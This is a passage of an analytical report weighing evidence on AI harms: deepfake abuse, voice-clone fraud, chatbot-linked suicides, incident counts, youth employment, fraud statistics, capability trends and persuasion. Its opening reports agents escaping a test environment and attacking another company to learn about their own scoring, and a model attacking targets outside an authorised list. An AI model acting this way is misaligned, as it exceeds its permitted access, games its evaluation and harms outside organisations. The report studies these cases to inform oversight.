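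Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sees incidents like these as engineering failures. On this view, someone built a poorly isolated test environment, connected powerful software to it and failed to monitor it. The remedy is better containment and monitoring, as it would be for a badly designed chemical plant, and attributing wishes to the software doesn't help. Anthropic's breaches fit this reading quite well, because its models were doing a cyber test and a mistake in the set-up put real organisations within their reach.

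Other researchers see misaligned behaviour, meaning that a system pursues something its developers did not want. The Hugging Face attack fits this reading better. Weak containment explains how the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them put effort into attacking another company to learn about their own scoring. It also can't explain AISI's later simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked a target outside an explicit list.

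The two readings are compatible, and people who treat them as rivals are often disagreeing about what to fix first. A secure environment would have prevented the damage in July whatever the agents were trying to do. But companies sell agents to work outside test environments, with access to email, code and customer accounts, where isolation helps much less. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, so the behaviour was not automatic, and training might reduce it.

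The NCSC has since published interim advice that addresses both possibilities. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC tells organisations to plan for agents that behave in unintended ways, and its measures include human oversight, access controls and a way to stop an agent quickly.

### Sexual images and cloned voices

AI's role in some harms to individuals is undisputed. In 2023 schoolchildren in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn photographs of more than 20 girls they knew into nude images. The following year a youth court convicted 15 of the children and gave each a year's probation. Because the images themselves were the harm, the court did not have to trace a long chain of causes. AI also made a clear difference, because few children could have produced convincing fakes by hand.

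The same thing can happen on a far larger scale when a popular product allows it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of images made by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The group is critical of X, and not every image showed a real person. But even a tenth of that number would be a lot, and users needed no skill or special software to make the images.

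Criminals have used voice cloning in some large and well-confirmed thefts. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The employee then transferred about $25 million to criminals. Arup later confirmed that the fraud had involved fake voices and images. Impersonating a boss is an old fraud, but here the fake call convinced an employee who had been suspicious of the first message.

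The evidence is much weaker in many family cases. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 about a caller who demanded a ransom while a voice exactly like her daughter's sobbed in the background. Her daughter was safe, and she paid nothing. DeStefano believes the voice was cloned, and she may be right. But fake kidnappers have used accomplices to cry on the phone for years, and a terrified parent can easily mistake a stranger's voice for their child's. Police reports that rely on victims to identify voice cloning will include some cases that involved no AI and miss some in which the victim never suspected it.

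### Deaths and lawsuits

Deaths by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot are the hardest cases to interpret. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

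In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, and declined to rule at that stage that the Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. The decision matters to other families because it means such a case can go forward. It did not establish that the chatbot contributed to the death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

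The transcripts in these cases are unusually good evidence because they record what the chatbot wrote. A court can use them to judge whether a product responded recklessly to a child in distress. Causation is much harder to establish, because a teenager may talk to a chatbot for hours because he is already desperate, and nobody can observe what he would have done without it. The same ambiguity affected the link between heavy use and loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial. But uncertainty about causation is a poor reason for a developer to wait, because a system that encourages a suicidal child to hide his distress is faulty even if it did not change the outcome.

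### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from the public, most of which link to news stories. Its editors decide whether an AI system was involved in an alleged harm or near miss, and group stories about the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) instead uses software to find and group news articles. The two methods give very different totals. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

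A 56% rise in the count need not mean that harm grew by 56%. If 1,000 qualifying events happen every year, and journalists cover 10% of them one year and 20% the next, the count doubles even though the number of events stays the same. After ChatGPT's launch, editors had good reason to commission stories about AI, and victims were more likely to suspect that AI was involved. Counts can also understate a rise in harm. Journalists will report the first cloned-voice fraud in a town but probably not the fiftieth, so the count may level off just as the harm becomes common.

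Incident counts can also hide differences in scale. An editor might record 3 million images from one chatbot as one incident and a single wrongful arrest as another. Press coverage can also suggest connections that nobody has established. The Brussels Times mentioned supermarket refrigeration failures in its article on the Commission attack, though it said their cause remained uncertain.

AI-assisted cyberattacks are especially easy to miscount. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says that an attacker's use of AI often leaves no trace in defenders' records, and that the true number of such attacks is probably higher than any security company can prove. Sophos sells protection against these attacks, but its reasoning is sound because a program looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Officials may also overcount them, since calling a breach "AI-enabled" makes it sound less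 like the victim's fault.

Developers can see their own customers' requests, but they can count only the misuse they detect. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). A higher number next year could mean more criminals or better detection. The figure also leaves out people who misuse open-weight models.

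Official counts avoid some of these problems, but they can fall when one would expect a rise. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in its 2024–25 reporting year and classed nearly half as nationally significant, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). In the year to August 2026, it supported victims in 337 incidents and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). Serious incidents seem to have fallen by more than half while attackers were adopting AI. The NCSC may have changed its definitions between the two reports, and the second year ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that it described in November. Still, anyone who cites rising counts as proof of growing harm should be able to explain this apparent fall.

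The FBI's figures on ARTEX need similar care. Attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments through one compromised backup service, but these were not confirmed breaches. Researchers also found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but didn't know how many belonged to criminals. Amazon set up decoy systems, which recorded ARTEX agents at work from early October to early November. According to IBTimes UK, Amazon could not verify the successes that the agents claimed elsewhere. But decoys don't depend on victims reporting attacks or journalists covering them, so if Amazon keeps the same decoys running, it can measure how the number of attempts changes from month to month.

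## Statistics on jobs, fraud and users in distress

Payroll records, fraud totals and a chatbot's usage logs give a government a better idea of how widespread a harm is than case reports do, because they also cover people to whom nothing newsworthy happened. A government can't learn from case reports whether a harm has reached a hundred people or a million. A graduate who blames AI for forty failed job applications may be right, but the government would need employment figures for all graduates to find out whether her experience is common.

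These statistics lack a clean comparison because nobody gave AI to some countries and withheld it from others. ChatGPT became available in November 2022, eight months after American interest rates began to rise and while employers were still getting used to remote work. A before-and-after comparison of the whole economy mixes the effects of all three changes. Researchers therefore compare groups that AI should have affected more with groups it should have affected less, and their results depend heavily on how they choose the groups.

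### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It tracks a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026.

Their main measure of an occupation's exposure to AI comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up each job. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and half if that would require extra software around the model. Exposure is therefore an estimate of what AI could do, and an occupation can score highly even if no employer in it uses AI.

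Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

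Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 1.9%. Employment across all ages rose by about 6% in these firms, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

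The 19% is a raw figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the declines of 13% and then 16% that earlier editions of the study led with. The researchers had adjusted those for firm-level shocks by comparing more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. If a bank freezes all hiring because interest rates have risen, this adjustment removes the effect of the freeze, but it doesn't remove a shock that hits only the bank's office jobs. The raw gap was 15% in the data to July 2025 and has since grown to 19%. The adjusted estimates still show a decline, but they are less precise in some samples and changed more than the raw ones when the researchers improved their data.

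There are decent reasons to suspect AI is a cause of the decline. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and is absent where they mainly use it for help with tasks. It is steepest in the states that use Claude most. It remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

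But exposed occupations differ in other ways. They employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for that, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed shrank from 18% to 9%. The researchers note that this adjustment might remove some of AI's effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

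The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind that in the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP firms, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree well on professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the discrepancy. Still, the 19% figure is for ADP's clients, which are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs, so it is not a reliable estimate for the whole American economy.

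### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that the effects studies like this attribute to AI may come from working from home. Managers find it harder to supervise and train a beginner they rarely meet, which makes an experienced recruit more attractive. The jobs that people can do at home are largely the ones that language models can help with, such as software development and management consulting. Across occupations, exposure to working from home and exposure to AI have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

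Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Analyzed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted that by 2025 the junior share of new hires would fall about 5 percentage points more in occupations with fairly high exposure than in those with fairly low exposure. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until it was indistinguishable from zero.

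The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. David Deming, a Harvard economist, points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, notes that other studies of American and British hiring have found a similar decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, also starting in 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so it can't have caused much of that year's decline.

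Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same adjustment for remote work in the ADP data, but it only reduced the decline in the most exposed jobs from 18% to 15%. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Neither team has resolved this conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls and define juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and job advertisements and define juniors by role and work history.

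When two influences overlap this much, a statistical model can separate them only by using the few occupations that score high on one and low on the other, such as receptionists, whose work is exposed to AI but hard to do from home. Small differences in the data can therefore change the result. The two influences may also have worked together. Deming suggests that remote work, which spread during the pandemic, split junior jobs into tasks that a machine could take over. If so, AI may now be taking over those tasks.

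### What happened at employers that adopted AI

A more direct approach is to find out which employers use AI and see whether they hire fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark, where the national statistics office can link survey answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, covering 11 occupations highly exposed to AI. They compared how adopters and non-adopters had fared before and after ChatGPT's launch.

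Workers who used chatbots earned more than those who didn't, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable change in earnings or hours after chatbots launched, and could rule out average effects above 2%. Their method can detect changes, since it found that chatbot users had become more likely to move into a new occupation.

Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several AI-exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the loss was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of staff, from a starting level of about 8%. A 13% cut in those jobs would have lowered the share by about one point, so they would almost certainly have detected a loss that large if AI adoption had caused it by the end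 of 2024. They calculate that employers' adoption explains at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point national decline.

The study could miss effects that don't come from an employer's own use of AI. For example, a marketing agency might stop hiring juniors because its clients now write their own copy with ChatGPT, or a law firm might delay hiring because it expects AI to improve. Humlum and Vestergaard consider such spillovers small, partly because 99.5% of non-adopters said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. But the survey reached people who had jobs, so it would miss those who never got one. The records also end in December 2024, before employers had the AI agents available in 2026.

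### Unemployment among graduates

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) also cites Fairlie and Wu (2026), who found no significant increase in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to other workers. This is evidence against a large rise in the number of graduates who want work and can't find any.

However, the unemployment rate is a poor measure of milder harm. EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* explains that the rate counts only people looking for work, so it leaves out a graduate who has given up. It also misses one who wanted to be a programmer but manages a shop instead. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore compatible with the ADP data, in which young people's jobs moved towards less exposed occupations while their total employment hardly changed.

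The unemployment rate can also overstate AI's effect. Recent graduates have a higher rate than the rest of the working-age population, but the gap predates ChatGPT. Employ America, a research group, notes that it existed before the pandemic and has been growing since early 2021. The New York Fed found that unemployment among younger graduates rose as remote jobs increased after the pandemic, and that AI didn't explain the rise, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

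Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment on why employers might hire fewer beginners. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra capacity long term, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or required judgement. When it required judgement, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. These are intentions rather than hiring decisions, but they are consistent with the American finding that jobs decline where AI does the task itself.

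Most of these studies find that employers in exposed occupations are hiring fewer young people, but their explanations differ. AI has probably contributed in the United States, given how the gap has grown since 2025 and where it is largest. It could account for anything from a small part of the 19% to most of it. This evidence justifies concern for people starting careers in office work whose tasks are easy to specify, but it doesn't support telling experienced workers that AI is already eliminating their jobs. Even for beginners, a net loss of jobs today might not be permanent. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses from a new technology show up before the jobs it creates.

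### More code, but not more users

AI's effects should appear first in software, because models are very good at programming and many programmers use them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured these effects at successive stages of production, in research that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

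Arithmetic explains some of this gap. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 77% as long, which allows 30% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would allow only 56% more. These proportions are invented to match the result, and coding activity is not the same as speed, but the example shows how a huge improvement in one task can lead to only a modest increase in releases.

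Downloads also depend on whether people want the software, and people don't have a third more time to use apps just because there are a third more of them. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value too, since a tool that a company writes for its own staff may never appear in public counts.

The Danish survey found the same thing in office work. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks for their employer, and many had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Work changed a lot, but hours and pay stayed the same. In occupations like these, a test showing that a model can do a task is weak evidence that anyone will lose a job, which is another reason for caution about the benchmarks of paid work.

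The findings on software and office work are a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic upheaval. They are less reassuring about crime, because an attack program can do harm without willing customers.

### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Employ America reports that 3.7% said they used it in September 2023. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share had risen from 18% to 22% over eight months.

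The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* notes. Until then it had asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about use in any part of the business. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered "no" in October and "yes" in December. These figures therefore don't establish that adoption has grown sixfold in three years. The rise from 18% to 22% is quick but not explosive, and it is more reliable because the wording stayed the same.

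The survey also counts businesses rather than people, and most businesses are small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI. Both figures can be right, because large firms employ many people and staff use chatbots without being told to. In Denmark, about 40% of workers had used one at work even where the employer neither encouraged it nor provided any tools. Only 7% in those workplaces used one daily, though, so people counted as using AI may rarely use it. Most American businesses still say they don't use AI at all, which leaves plenty of room for existing abilities to spread and have larger effects.

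### Fraud losses and the part due to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes the most widely cited American figures on internet crime. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints, with reported losses of nearly $21 billion, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. Its 2025 report was the first to give separate totals for cases involving AI, with about 22,000 complaints and $893 million in losses. These cases made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses, and their average loss was roughly twice the overall average.

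The method behind the $893 million figure is weak. The FBI counted complaints that contained information about AI, so the total depends on what victims knew and chose to write. It can miss fraud that used AI, because someone who receives a perfectly written email from a fake bank can't tell whether a model wrote it. It may also count fraud that didn't use AI. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, where criminals often claim that their AI picks winning stocks. A victim who repeats that claim in a complaint has mentioned AI, even if the criminals only used a website with invented profits.

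It is unclear from the trend in total losses whether fraud would have grown as fast without AI. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, when criminals gained access to language models. But they had almost tripled between 2019 and 2022, from $3.5 billion to $10.3 billion, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Cryptocurrency, organised scam centres and more time spent online were already increasing fraud. Even if all the losses that victims connected with AI were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase between 2024 and 2025.

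Unreported fraud is a far larger unknown. People reported about $10 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission for 2023. The commission estimated that the true total was between $23.7 billion and $158.3 billion, depending on how many victims of large frauds did not report them. That range is so wide that AI could be adding several billion dollars a year without a visible change in the totals.

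Official statistics show that fraud is a very large problem and that AI is involved in some of it, but not how much AI adds to the risk. Investigators could estimate this better by checking the recordings and messages from a random sample of complaints for signs of AI, instead of relying on victims' impressions. They would still have to judge which frauds would have succeeded without AI.

### ChatGPT users in distress

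In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis. The last column converts these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users Sam Altman reported earlier that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
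| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together, because one person may appear in several of them. Multiplying the weekly numbers by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will be in distress the following week.

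OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could change the numbers a lot. Even if its software wrongly flagged only one in every 2,000 users as suicidal, it would produce about 400,000 false cases, a third of the total. The software will also miss people who don't reveal what they intend. Only OpenAI can see all the conversations, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

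Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users in distress would not show how many are in distress because of it. Most callers to a suicide hotline are in distress too, but that is not evidence that the hotline caused their distress. Any product with 800 million users will have a very large number who are suicidal.

OpenAI's figure is weak evidence on whether ChatGPT's users are worse off than the general population. In a US government survey for 2023, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If a period of suicidal planning lasted five or six weeks on average, about 0.15% of adults would be in one in any given week, the same share that OpenAI found among its users. If it lasted one week, the expected share would be under 0.03%, and ChatGPT's users would look much worse off than average. Nobody knows the actual average. The comparison is also inexact because ChatGPT's users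 live around the world, include teenagers, and don't all tell a chatbot how they feel.

The estimate is more useful for showing how much depends on ChatGPT's answers. If it responded dangerously to only 1% of the 1.2 million people, that would be 12,000 people a week, whatever the cause of their distress. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations for the test. But the model improved substantially within a few months, which suggests that the earlier failures were partly avoidable.

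To estimate the harm itself, researchers would need to compare similar people who had used different versions of the product, or none. OpenAI could make part of this comparison by giving an updated model to a random half of its users a few weeks early. That sample would be far larger than the 981 people in the trial by Fang and colleagues. OpenAI would also need to find out what happened to those users after they closed the app, which its conversation logs don't record.

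## How further progress would make each concern larger

The figures on jobs, fraud and distress describe the effects of AI systems that people were using by mid-2026 at the latest. Progress could enlarge those effects by five routes:

- Developers build better frontier models.
- The price of a given ability falls.
- Open-weight models catch up with closed ones.
- Organisations give AI more of their work and more access to their systems.
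- AI speeds up AI research, so that everything else happens sooner.

Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the damage per success. Better models mainly raise the success rate, while lower prices and open-weight copies mainly raise the number of attempts. Deeper use of AI by organisations raises the damage per success, because a criminal who takes over a company's AI agent can reach everything the agent can.

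### Wider access and higher performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that anyone who spends a given sum gets a better model than before. In their notation, a developer who invests *i* dollars gets performance

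*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve the first function and better training methods improve the second. Every improvement produces both effects at once.

In 2017, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues separately estimate that better chips halve the cost every two years and better methods halve it every nine months. Together, these estimates imply that the cost falls about 160-fold in four years, which roughly matches the actual drop.

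Companies that spend the most usually reach each new ability first, and by the time others catch up, the leaders have moved on. If the leaders hit a ceiling beyond which more computing power gained them nothing, the performance effect would stop for them, but the access effect would continue until everyone else had reached the ceiling too. A halt at the frontier would therefore leave three of the five routes open: lower prices, open-weight copies and deeper use by organisations.

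A halt in progress could even remove a protection. While the leading developers are ahead, they can use their better models to find and fix vulnerabilities before anyone attacks with a weaker model. If progress stopped and others caught up, the leaders would lose that advantage, although they could still afford to run more copies. Safety would then depend largely on whether the ability favours attackers or defenders.

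### Longer tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of progress at the frontier. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, which falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

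According to the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's later estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

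The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between the first and last rows, doubling about every 4.7 months. But the last row is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anything from about 3.5 to 5.6 months, even if the GPT-4 figure is exact.

The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks. As of January 2026, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

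Some tenfold increases in the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive than it does on METR's chart, and the progress since then more impressive.

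METR published a longer set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics, but this is much harder when success is slow to confirm or difficult to define.

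Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He writes that, at 80% reliability, the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could handle grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. METR agrees with part of this. It warns on its tracker that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, and that the human completion times are those of a newcomer to a project rather than someone who knows it well.

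Naam's objection matters more for jobs than for hacking. An employee's success often depends on what a manager or client thinks weeks later, but an attacker knows at once whether a stolen password works. Hacking therefore resembles the tasks on which models have improved fastest.

In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and in May it reported that the newest models were ahead of both trends. AISI's tasks become uninformative once models solve nearly all of them, so the exact rate is uncertain, but models are clearly completing longer tasks over time.

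### Cheaper attacks and open-weight copies

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Last year's best performance therefore gets cheaper, though the best current model may still be expensive.

If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, an attack like GPT-6.2 Astra's on AISI's simulated network, which typically cost $168, would cost between $17 and $34 a year later. A $10,000 budget would then pay for 300 to 600 attempts instead of 60.

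A further fall in the price of an attack can matter a great deal, even though $168 is already cheap. Suppose a criminal can steal $5,000 from a certain kind of small business, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each attempt brings in $50 on average, so attacks that lose money at $168 each become profitable at $34. A gradual fall in price can therefore cause a sudden rise in attacks.

The criminal also needs a model that won't refuse, and safeguards are easiest to remove from open-weight models. Estimates of how far these models lag behind closed ones vary with the method. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, while AISI's report that December put it at four to eight months. If the lag in hacking ability is four to seven months, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027, and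 GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the $168 figure, between March and June 2027.

These dates assume that the lag in general benchmark scores also applies to long attacks, and that companies will release their most dangerous open-weight models. Either assumption may be wrong. Running a large model also requires powerful computers, though criminals can rent them. The dates are still plausible enough to plan around, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh also expects such models during 2027.

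### AI's part in AI research

From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a year brings about as much progress as two years did before.

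Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. If so, Anthropic would have sped up by only about a fifth without AI's help. METR considers both figures very uncertain and puts the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. The scores cover work that is easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

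Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed about some of the conclusions. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's report is far better evidence than Anthropic's informal staff polls, in which employees guessed that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive.

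People are still essential to AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had concluded that AI by itself "can't yet make the most important contributions" to training a model. In an earlier METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. With up to $10,000 each, the best two achieved gains of only about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so human work was more cost-effective on large budgets. Those two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are older than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October.

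In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. METR's evidence is too weak to support a date. Doing research without people also differs from doubling its pace, because it requires the kind of judgement that METR found lacking in November.

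Even a doubled pace would make the other concerns more urgent. An ability that society expected in two years would arrive in one, but courts, hospitals and software maintainers would not prepare for it twice as fast.

### Persuasion depends more on training than on size

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger language models are proportionately more persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers measured how far each conversation moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale.

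Larger models were more persuasive, but only slightly. A model trained with ten times the computing power of the largest existing ones would be an estimated 1.6 points more persuasive, and one trained with a hundred times the computing power 3.2 points more. Training after the initial stage mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were about the same size.

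The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would best change a person's mind. When this model chose among the replies of a small open-weight model that could run on a laptop, their persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could do the same, so persuasive AI can spread even if the most advanced models don't improve.

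Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, a small effect given how often people worry about it.

The models' claims were often inaccurate. When the researchers asked the March version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But a model told to make things up was no more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. One of their training methods raised accuracy by about 5 points without making the models less persuasive. Developers may therefore be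 able to reduce the falsehoods, though this would not stop a user who wants them.

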